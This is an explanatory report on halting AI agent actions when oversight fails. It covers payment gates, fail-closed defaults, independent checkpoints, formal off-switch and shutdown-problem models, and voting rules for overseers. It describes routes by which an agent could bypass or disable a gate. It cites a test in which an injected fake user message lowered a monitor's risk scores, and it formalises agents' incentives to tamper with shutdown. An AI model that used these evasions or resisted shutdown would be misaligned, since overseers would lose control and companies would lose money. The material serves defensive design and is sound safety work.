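# Stopping an AI agent's action when its oversight fails: kill switches, escalation paths and fail-safe design

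## What it takes to stop one action by an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It can send a payment, delete a file or run a program, then use the result to choose its next step without waiting for a person. Companies put checks around agents because models make mistakes and outsiders can deceive them. These checks include fixed rules, monitors that watch what an agent does and raise an alarm, and people who approve particular actions and can switch the agent off. Together they make up the oversight stack. Stopping a particular action is hard when part of the stack is offline, slow or mistaken.

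Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. A supplier emails to say that it has changed banks, and an invoice for $40,000 falls due the same day. The company requires a clear result from a monitor and the approval of a named employee for a payment this large to a new account. The monitor is offline, the employee does not answer, and the agent is about to send the money. The change of account may be genuine, but it also fits a common fraud called business email compromise, in which a criminal poses by email as a supplier or a manager and redirects a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025.

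### From the model's request to a final payment

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, tools such as email or expense software, and an environment that determines which files and systems the agent can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" more broadly, for all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools and affects anything outside itself. Because usage varies, this report uses "agent program" for the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out the actions it requests.

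Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the invoice case, the model produces a short structured text that names a payment tool and gives the amount, the payee and the account number. No money has moved at that point. The agent program reads the text, runs the matching code and sends the result back to the model, which produces its next output. The cycle repeats until an output contains no tool request. If the program does not run the code, the payment is not made, and if it does not send the result back, the model does not produce a next step.

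A stop can therefore come from outside the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that when an agent resists being switched off, the model's resistance is only text until the program executes it, and that people can stop the program, which is conventional software, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. However, a customer's check cannot block a tool call that the customer's program doesn't carry out. Anthropic runs the code for some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer usually learns of the call after it has finished. The payment tool, by contrast, runs in the company's own software.

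That software is the natural place for a gate, a check that an action must pass before the program carries it out. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) places most runtime checks at the point where the program sends a request to a tool, because the action can still be inspected and has had no outside effect. The paper reserves such checks for cases where the event is visible beforehand, the rule gives a definite enough answer, people can tolerate the interruption, and later review would come too late. A $40,000 transfer to a new account meets all four conditions.

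Once past the gate, the agent program attaches a credential, the key that identifies the company to the bank, and sends a payment order. The company's control then weakens in stages. Under the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, a section of the state's commercial code, the sender can cancel if the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. After acceptance, the sender can cancel only if the bank agrees or a payment system rule allows it. If the money travels over Fedwire, the US central bank's system for transfers between banks, settlement is "immediate, final and irrevocable", according to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service*.

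Once a transfer has gone through, the remaining option is to try to recover the money. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how an FBI team contacts the recipient's bank and requests a freeze on the account. According to FBI figures reported by the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026), there were 3,900 incidents in 2025, involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft, of which $679 million (58%) was frozen. The team takes only reported cases that meet its criteria, so this rate is probably a poor guide to the chance of freezing the money from a transfer that nobody questions for a week.

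Recovering from an action also differs from stopping it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) defines the event to be explained as the change of state itself, here the posting of the transfer to the ledger. A later reversal does not erase the fact that the posting occurred. The paper separates approval from occurrence for the same reason. A bank may refuse an approved payment, and an unapproved one may go through by another route.

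### Refusing, pausing, halting, revoking and shutting down

"Stopping the agent" can mean at least five things, and they do not have the same effect on the $40,000.

| Form of stop | What happens | Effect on the payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the action | The gate rejects the request and the program returns an error to the model | The money stays | The model keeps running and may request the payment again, perhaps in smaller amounts |
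| Pausing it | The program holds the request until someone decides or a deadline passes | The money stays for now | Somebody still has to decide |
| Halting it midway | The program or the bank interrupts a payment already under way | Depends on whether the bank has accepted the order | The company's records may disagree with the bank's |
| Revoking access | An administrator withdraws the key to the bank account | Blocks later orders but does not recall this one | Legitimate payments under the same key fail too |
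| Shutting down the agent | An operator ends the agent program | No new requests, but an order already at the bank proceeds | Unfinished tasks, including ones that other systems will still carry out |

Whether a system should refuse an action or pause it depends on what its check has established. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a paper on runtime enforcement, distinguishes a denial, where the system has checked the authority for an action and found it lacking, from a halt, where it cannot determine whether the authority exists. A halt triggers an attempt to restore the missing information. The invoice agent's case calls for a halt. Nobody has judged the payment to be bad, so the sensible response is to hold it and look for someone who can judge it.

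*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes six interventions, one of which is blocking. Under its design, the system must be able to intervene at every point in a sequence of actions but may let most actions pass, because the paper argues that indiscriminate blocking destroys an agent's usefulness. The system therefore has to avoid both missed stops, which let harmful actions through, and needless stops, which halt harmless ones.

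The order of the steps can matter as much as the choice of steps. Under the New York rule, if the company and its bank have agreed on a security procedure, a cancellation must also pass that procedure unless the bank waives this requirement. If the same bank key is used to place and cancel orders, an administrator who revokes it at the first sign of trouble may lose the ability to cancel the order that caused the alarm. A full shutdown has a similar weakness, because, as Perez observes, it leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, each of which must still be closed.

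### How oversight degrades

Degradation means that part of the oversight stack is missing, late, wrong, overloaded, in conflict with another part, or under an attacker's control. In the invoice example as first described, the monitor and the approver are absent. We can't infer anything about the payment from their silence, because they would be equally silent for a genuine change of bank and for a fraud.

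A late answer is a less obvious failure than no answer. The employee may reject the payment at five o'clock, after the bank accepted the order at four. An approval can also come too early, as when the employee approves the invoice in the morning and the supplier's account number changes at noon. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, call this the evaluation-execution gap. Their remedy ties each approval to the facts it relied on, cancels the permission when a relevant fact changes, and checks again when the action is dispatched. The guarantee covers only changes that reach the system's log and actions that pass through its checkpoint, so it would not cover an account number that somebody edits in an unconnected spreadsheet.

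A running monitor may still be wrong. It might rate the payment as routine because the supplier's name and the amount match earlier invoices.

Approvers often give wrong answers because they are overloaded. Anthropic reports that when a task requires dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the repeated requests for permission. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people it is meant to help. If the $40,000 payment is the ninetieth request of the afternoon, a click on "approve" is weak evidence that anyone looked at the account number. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes that, before relying on a reviewer, the system test whether that person's role, workload, queue and deadline are acceptable, and defer or stop if they are not. This is sensible, though workload is only a proxy for attention.

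The monitor may flag the new account and the employee may approve the payment anyway, or two monitors may disagree. The system then needs a rule for combining the answers, such as a vote or a veto. It also needs an escalation path, an ordered list of who is asked next and within what time. Someone on that list must hold stop authority, the recognised power to halt the action. Laws and company policies do not always give this authority to the person who is technically able to stop the action.

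Finally, an overseer may be compromised. A criminal who controls the employee's mailbox can send the approval. Industrial safety has a precedent in the Triton malware, which investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. According to Perez, its makers built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe condition, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

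Some oversight failures are easier for the agent program to detect than others. It can use a timer to detect a monitor's silence and compare monitors' answers to detect disagreement. But if a mistaken or compromised monitor wrongly reports "clear", the program can't distinguish that report from a correct one.

### Fail-closed, fail-open and the safe state

When a check fails, a fail-closed design blocks the action and a fail-open design lets it proceed. For example, if the monitor is offline, a fail-closed gate holds a $40,000 transfer that a fail-open gate would send. *Trust Is Not a Score* makes its gates fail-closed so that a failed supervision check never results in automatic approval.

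Holding this payment makes financial sense. If a late payment costs the company $200 and a fraudulent one costs the full $40,000, holding is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about one in 200. These figures are invented, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion. Partnership on AI classes financial transactions as irreversible, along with deleting data and sending communications, and treats irreversibility as a reason for stronger controls. A fail-closed gate responds only to failures that the program can notice, so it protects against a silent monitor but not against one that wrongly reports "clear".

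Blocking an action can also cause harm. A safe state is one in which people can leave a system without further harm, and whether stopping a system puts it in a safe state depends on the system. Perez gives the example of a process plant. A refinery or reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction, and an operator who abruptly cuts the power or closes a valve can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was meant to prevent. The shutdown must follow a sequence that engineers design in advance and that trained operators and automatic systems carry out. Many plants have a fail-safe design in which loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state, but this works because engineers first worked out what that state is.

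Software has milder versions of the same problem. If an operator kills the invoice agent after the bank has accepted the order but before the program has recorded it, the company's books show the invoice as unpaid, and a restarted agent may pay it again. The system is therefore in a safe state only if the program is idle, the payment is unsent or its status at the bank is known, the records show the request as held, nothing retries it automatically, and a person who can decide what to do with it knows that it is waiting.

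### What makes a stop independent

Holding the payment does little good if whatever is trying to send it can also release the hold. Wu and colleagues offer the most explicit test for this. They group components into trust domains, each made up of everything one party effectively controls, where control includes the power to update software, recover lost credentials and change rules. They then ask which domains, acting together, can make the action happen.

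One worked case is a bank transfer by an AI agent, diagrammed in two versions with the same number of components. In one, a single domain controls the agent, the policy service, the bank interface, the ledger connection and the credentials, so one party can complete the transfer alone. In the other, a second domain controls the final checkpoint, its acceptance rule and its updates, so the transfer needs both domains.

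For a checkpoint to be independent of the agent's side, that side must be unable to do any of four things:

- alter the rule, for example by editing the payment limit in a settings file;
- supply everything the rule relies on, as when the gate asks whether someone has verified the new account and the agent itself fills in "yes";
- disable the check, for example by forcing the monitor to report "clear";
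- go around it. If the agent can run arbitrary commands and the bank key sits in a file it can read, it can send the order to the bank directly and the gate never comes into play.

An approver also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, which is easy to overlook. Someone who reads only the agent's summary of the supplier's email can act separately from the agent but has no independent way to check the request. Calling the supplier on a number that was on file before the email arrived would provide one. *Trust Is Not a Score* reports a test that shows the same problem in an automated monitor. In a research system, a language-model monitor scored each tool request, and any request that scored 3 out of 10 or higher was held until a person decided. When the system's builders inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12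 of 30 runs dropped below the threshold. The message's false claim of authority was in the same text that the monitor used to compute its score. Thirty runs on one system do not give a general failure rate, but the mechanism would apply to any monitor that reads only what the agent reads.

An independent stop also cannot depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez argues that an instruction to allow shutdown, however firmly phrased, is only one more factor in the model's decision, and concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. An agent may also obey the wrong person. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed a display name to match the owner's.

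Adding approvers does not necessarily help. Wu and colleagues describe a rule that requires two of three people to approve a payment. If one office can reset all three people's credentials, it can supply both approvals, so the rule gives no protection against someone who controls that office. They found a related weakness in their own company's signing device. Ordinary signing required five separately controlled domains, but one of them could replace the certificates of two others, which reduced the requirement to three. These results come from models of systems, not measurements of deployed ones, and an overlooked recovery procedure could overturn any of them. An analysis of who controls what will also miss common-cause failures. Two monitors under separate owners may satisfy every condition and still go offline together because both run in the same data centre.

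## Formal models of whether an agent accepts being switched off

Keeping the stop out of the agent's control matters most if the agent has a reason to work around it. Several formal models describe when an agent would have such a reason. They treat the agent as a procedure that assigns each option an expected value and picks the option with the highest, so "believes" and "prefers" are shorthand for the probabilities and rankings in that calculation. Language models may not work this way, so the formal models are a better guide to which designs create a reason to resist than to how today's agents behave. Each formal model also makes assumptions about the shutdown button and the person who presses it, and these assumptions stop holding when oversight degrades.

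### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an agent without that reason. Their agent tries to maximise the benefit to a person but is unsure what benefits that person. It moves first and can take an action at once, bypassing oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

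Suppose, using invented figures, that the action is a payment worth +10 to the company with probability 0.7 and -20 with probability 0.3.

| The agent's choice | Payment is good (0.7) | Payment is harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless overseer | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring beats the next best option by 6, which is the expected harm that the overseer prevents (0.3 × 20). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person decides rationally, deferring never makes the agent worse off on average, and it makes the agent strictly better off whenever the agent gives some probability to both benefit and harm. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which cannot make a decision worse on average.

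The proof assumes that the button works, that the person knows whether the action is good, and that consulting the person does not itself reduce the payoff. In the example, acting at once would be the better choice if this reduction were more than 6.

The agent must also treat the person's decision as evidence. If it assumes the person approves every payment with the same probability, deferring is worth that probability times 1, which is never more than the value of acting.

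### When the overseer makes mistakes

Now let the overseer give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the payment is good or harmful. Good payments then go through less often and harmful ones sometimes slip past:

7(1 - *e*) - 6*e* = 7 - 13*e*

Acting is still worth 1, so it is better than deferring once *e* exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. This agent will therefore defer even to an overseer who is only slightly better than a coin toss.

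The agent tolerates less human error as it becomes more confident. If it gives the payment a probability *p* of being good, acting is better than deferring once *e* exceeds 2(1 - *p*)/(2 - *p*). This threshold is about 9.5% at *p* = 0.95 and about 2% at *p* = 0.99. An agent that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding a person is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But by the same calculation, an agent that is wrongly certain would also override a person who might err.

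Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For such a person, and for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives the incentive to defer:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is what the agent would lose if the switch were triggered at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

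If an overseer approves everything, deferring to that person is worth 7 - 6 = 1, the same as acting without asking. The agent therefore loses nothing by asking, even though the overseer's answer is of no use to the company. This makes an agent's willingness to ask poor evidence that its oversight works.

These results depend largely on the agent's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that when the person is fallible, an agent will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Their *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds that a badly designed question can make a sound overseer look unreliable. Someone who has to choose between two options that she cannot rank may answer differently on different days, and an agent without uncertainty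 will treat this as error and stop deferring. This is more likely when an approval screen offers only "yes" and "no".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes an agent less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues in which an agent that infers what a fallible person wants can serve that person better than one that follows orders. This counts against deference if the agent's model of the person is good, which is hard for the agent itself to establish. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information in their game. With other sources, an agent might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

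### When the overseer is silent

Suppose instead that the overseer never errs when present but gives no answer with probability *q*, whether or not the payment is good. The value of deferring then depends on how the system treats silence.

- If silence means permission, deferring is worth 7(1 - *q*) + *q*, because an unanswered payment goes ahead and is worth 1 on average.
- If silence means refusal, deferring is worth 7(1 - *q*), because an unanswered payment is worth nothing.

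With *q* = 0.2, the values are 5.8 under the permission rule and 5.6 under the refusal rule. By the agent's own estimate, the permission rule is always better by *q* × 1. Acting at once becomes the better choice under the refusal rule when *q* exceeds 6/7, but it is never better under the permission rule.

The agent's preference is nevertheless a bad basis for the default. Permission looks better only because the agent estimates that an unreviewed payment is worth +1, and the overseer was supposed to check that estimate. A small error could also reverse the result, because permission is the better rule only when the probability of a good payment is above two-thirds. If the true probability is 0.65 rather than 0.7, an unreviewed payment is worth -0.5.

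The overseer may also be more likely to stay silent when a payment is harmful, since a fraudster can choose a holiday weekend or flood the overseer with requests. If good payments add 7 in total value, harmful ones subtract 6, and the overseer misses 10% of the good and 50% of the harmful, then treating silence as permission is worth 7 - 6 × 0.5 = 4, and treating it as refusal is worth 7 × 0.9 = 6.3.

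Finally, a refusal can be temporary. If a good payment is still worth 9 after a delay, and the overseer decides after returning, then holding unanswered payments is worth 7 - 0.7*q, which is more than permission's 7 - 6*q even by the agent's own estimate. However, the 6/7 threshold shows that a refusal rule can give an agent a reason to bypass a person who hardly ever answers. The rule is safest where the agent cannot act without an answer.

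### When the person and the agent know different things

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption made so far that the person knows everything relevant, but keeps a working switch and a perfectly rational person. In its main example, an agent has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

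| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | -5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | -1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on 2.0, which is worth (-1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the plan is worth (3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So in the best joint plan, the agent bypasses the person when the code is legacy, even though she never makes a mistake, because she can't see which code she is approving.

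The natural remedy is for the agent to state the type of code in its request. The person can then approve the two good combinations and refuse the others, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent can communicate everything it has observed, at least one optimal plan has it always defer. Partial remedies are less dependable because they can make the agent defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the person see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the agent then waits for only one of the two types of code. The extra information allows a better combination of outcomes, but the agent must act alone more often to reach it. Allowing the agent a few more messages can also reduce how often it defers.

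The paper argues that bypassing the person can be undesirable even when it gives her a higher payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. I find the example more useful as a warning about approval requests, since a request that omits the decisive fact weakens oversight even when the switch works and the person is attentive. The fix also depends on the agent reporting truthfully, which the model ensures by giving both players the same goal.

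### Training that does not teach an agent to avoid interruption

The off-switch game takes the agent's calculation as given. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* examines how operators' interruptions during training affect what a reinforcement learning agent learns. Such an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, a warehouse robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it receives nothing. The average reward for going outside is therefore about 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Similarly, an agent might learn to disable its off switch.

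Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. They want the agent to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, scores an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next, so a forced shutdown does not lower the score. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even a forced one, so interruptions affect its scores. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

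The theorem holds for any rule about when to interrupt, so the operator doesn't have to be competent. However, the reward function must be correct, and early in training there must be some chance that pressing the button has no effect, so that the agent can explore. This chance shrinks towards zero as training continues.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, which learns to behave optimally in any deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible. They offer this proof in reply to the objection that an agent can work out that shutdown would reduce its reward without learning this from interruptions. The proof covers only agents built to their specification, however, and an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to leave its work in a safe state in case somebody does.

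### Why usefulness and shutdown can conflict

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) sets three requirements for an agent: it should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley's theorems suggest that these requirements are hard to meet together.

In the basic set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions behind the main result:

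- the agent's ranking of two options does not change when other options become available;
- its rankings are consistent, so that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
- it does not mind a shift of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it is indifferent to tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what follows.

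Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it to be pressed will try to cause the press. Thornley then argues that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

The last theorem adds a trade-off, in that patience makes an agent better at long tasks but also willing to give up more to keep itself running. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and shutdown at 0, and tampering would cut the chance of the shutdown button being pressed from 50% to 10%. Tampering then raises its expected value by 4. If the reward arrives ten steps later and the agent discounts each step by 10%, it would give up to about 1.4 in immediate reward to tamper. With a discount of 1% per step, it would give up to about 3.6.

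In Thornley's model, the button works whenever someone presses it. The model represents that person only as a probability of pressing the button, so their competence doesn't matter. Thorstad's main objection is that this leaves out the information in a shutdown request, which should lead a sensible agent to revise its beliefs. In the payment example, a refusal from an overseer who is wrong one time in five lowers the payment's expected value from +1 to about -9. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also object to tampering after such a request, which contradicts the sixth assumption.

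Thornley argues that it is hard to train an aversion to tampering, and hard to make an agent that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want and still be far from causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That reply is reasonable for catastrophes but less reassuring for a single payment, where one ordinary mistake is enough to cause the harm. The reply also assumes that the agent receives a request. If the overseer is offline, the agent has no request to update on, and Thornley's original set-up applies.

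Thornley has also proposed a solution in which the agent has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. According to *The Veto Variable*, this would not require any uncertainty about the agent's goal. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents trained this way in small simulated grids became nearly neutral about the length of a run and performed near-optimally for whatever length they got. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one even if the long one achieves far more, and that the potential loss has no upper limit.

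### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A designer could instead give the agent a bonus for obeying a stop command. Benavoli and colleagues show why a finite bonus fails. Suppose the bonus is 25 and each task is worth 10. The agent obeys when one or two tasks remain, but with three left it would gain 30 by continuing. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because every obedient option then has the same infinite value and the agent has no reason to prefer good work to bad.

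Their solution is lexical priority, in which the agent first compares options by whether they comply with the command and considers the value of the task only to break a tie. No amount of completed work can then outweigh a stop command, but the agent can still choose the best option that complies. They recommend building this order into the agent, because an agent that learned it from examples might learn only which instruction was more common.

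Absolute priorities cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always risks killing someone, so a strict rule against killing could forbid driving to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues reply that "shut down when told" is much clearer than a rule against killing, as long as the surrounding system can reach a safe state afterwards, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They leave open how to implement the scheme.

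The result assumes that the command reaches the agent and means what it appears to mean. In the model, people can misjudge the task but not whether they want a shutdown. The model also doesn't cover the absence of a command. If a designer records that absence as "do not shut down", the same strict priority makes the agent keep running, which is wrong when the only person who could have sent the command is unreachable. The agent would also give an impostor's command absolute priority unless something outside the ranking checks who sent it.

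### An agent whose main goal is to be shut down

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes reversing an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown its primary goal. The agent does useful work if it can't achieve that goal. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments), with a shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can quickly get out and reach the button. For example, if the worry is unrestricted web access, visiting a particular website could trigger the shutdown.

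An informal theorem states what would make this safe:

- for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers test an agent between those two levels before they try a more powerful one;
- that agent escapes and presses the button immediately;
- the developers then stop building stronger agents.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody builds the dangerous agent. Conitzer calls them strong and presents them mainly to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be to achieve.

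The agent might waste time looking for an exit, but Conitzer replies that designers can make giving up after a short attempt its best choice. People might also come to depend on an agent that later escapes, so an agent should find an exit either immediately or never. No comparable technical fix stops operators from restarting the agent in a stronger sandbox each time it escapes. Training can also interfere with shutdown, since an agent with a general instruction to complete every objective may postpone shutting down until it has finished the secondary task.

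The button must actually shut the agent down, since an agent still running after a press might gather resources to make sure the press had registered. But nobody has to judge when to press it, which helps when overseers are absent. People must still decide beforehand which abilities are dangerous, and afterwards whether to restart the agent.

The proposal offers little protection for a single payment, because shutdown depends on the agent's ability, not on the harm an action would do. An invoice agent that can't leave the inner sandbox can still pay a fraudster, and one that finds a way out may shut down halfway through a transfer.

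## Calculations for overseers that fail, disagree or fall silent

Whether to stop a particular payment depends on the harm it might do, weighed against the cost of stopping it for nothing. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *p* the probability that the action is harmful. On average, stopping costs (1 - *p*) × *C* and proceeding costs *p* × *H*, so stopping is cheaper when

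*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

In the invoice example, *C* is $200 and *H* is $40,000, which gives the threshold of about one in 200 (0.5%) stated earlier, so even a payment that is 99% likely to be genuine should wait. Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the medical version, in which the harm of treating a healthy patient replaces *C* and the benefit of treating a sick one replaces *H*.

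Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, applies this reasoning to card payments. In the example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and costs it $20 in customer annoyance if it is genuine. Approving a payment loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is genuine. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. Elkan also warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. A company that counts the $40,000 both as a loss from sending and as a saving from holding would wrongly halve its threshold.

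The rule needs a probability, but a monitor's score may not be one. Suppose developers train a monitor on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, but only one in 1,000 of the company's real payments is fraudulent. Elkan's correction for a change in base rate converts a score of 50% to a real probability of 0.1%. The score must reach about 83% before the real probability passes 0.5%.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

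The simple rule assumes that a stop prevents all the harm and does none of its own. Let *D* be the damage that a stop does whether or not the action was harmful, and let *r* be the fraction of the harm that it prevents. The threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *rH*)

If halting the invoice agent midway leaves records that cost $2,000 to reconcile, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 5.5%. If the halt also comes so late that the company can save only half the money, the threshold rises to 10.9%. When *D* is larger than *rH*, the threshold exceeds 100% and stopping is never worthwhile. An operator who can only cut the power to a running chemical reactor is in this position. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar adjustment for treatments that have side effects and only partly work.

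A gentler stop lowers *D* and so justifies stopping on weaker evidence. According to Perez, an escalator's ordinary "glide stop" slows the steps gradually, while its emergency button halts them at once and can injure riders. A payment's equivalent of the glide stop is to hold the request before the program sends it, when there are no half-finished records to repair.

### Combining three overseers' answers

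A company with several overseers also needs a voting rule to combine their answers. To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose that three overseers check every payment and make mistakes independently. In this invented example, each misses 10% of harmful payments and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones.

| Votes needed to stop a payment | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments stopped |
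|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Under the any-one rule, a harmful payment gets through only if all three overseers miss it (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but a harmless one gets through only if all three clear it (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If all three must agree to stop a payment, harmless payments are rarely blocked, but a single miss lets a fraud through.

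Engineers face the same choice in the automatic systems that shut down industrial plants. They write the three rules as 1oo3, 2oo3 and 3oo3, where "2oo3" means that two out of three units must signal a shutdown, or "trip". IEC 61508 is the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides formulas for the failure probability of several arrangements, including 1oo2, 1oo3 and 2oo3. IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless, or "spurious", trips for each safety function. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* reports that spurious trips led many plants to switch from one sensor, or two with a 1oo2 vote, to three with a 2oo3 vote, and calls this a good idea.

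One faulty unit can still stop a plant that uses a 2oo3 vote. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when one of its three voting controllers failed. The article classes the trip as an intended protective action, because the design requires a controller with a critical internal fault to disable its outputs. The turbine's owner still lost production, so a calculation of needless stops should include trips of this kind.

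Voting also works only if the overseers answer the same question and someone has decided in advance how to combine their answers. In the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, one crew followed an air traffic controller and the other followed its automatic warning system.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the choice of rule

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) argues that an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors combine. In a hierarchy, each level must approve a project before it moves up to the next, so any level can stop it. In a polyarchy, the organisation accepts a project as soon as any one member approves it. With the three overseers above, a hierarchy misses 0.1% of harmful payments and a polyarchy misses 27.1%.

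An escalation path can become a polyarchy by accident. If the agent program sends a refused payment to a second approver, and then to a third, any of the three can release it. To preserve the first approver's veto, the program would have to pass on only approved payments, or let a later approver overrule a refusal only with new evidence. There is some financial pressure to use a polyarchy, because it needs fewer checks. The first overseer usually clears a harmless payment, so a polyarchy needs about 1.05 checks per harmless payment, compared with about 2.85 in a hierarchy.

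Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, work out how many approvals a committee should require. If *m* is each member's rate of missing harmful projects, *f* the rate of wrongly refusing good ones and *n* the number of members, their result implies that any one member should be able to stop a project when

(*p* × *H*) / ((1 - *p*) × *C*) ≥ (*f* / (1 - *m*)) × ((1 - *f*) / *m*)^(*n* - 1)

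Here *p* is the share of harmful projects among those that reach the committee. For the three overseers, the right-hand side is about 5. If *C* is $200 and *H* is $40,000, a single veto is the cheapest of the three rules when more than about one payment in 41 is harmful. A majority rule is cheapest when the share is between one in 41 and one in 6,800. Below that, the cheapest rule is unanimity, where all three overseers must agree to stop a payment. If one payment in 1,000 is harmful, the expected cost per 1,000 payments is about $28,500 with a single veto, $2,600 with a majority rule and $10,900 with unanimity.

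These figures count against giving every overseer a veto over every payment, but are more favourable to a veto over a small class of risky payments. More than one in 41 large payments to accounts that have just changed may well be fraudulent, even if fraud is rarer across the company's payments as a whole.

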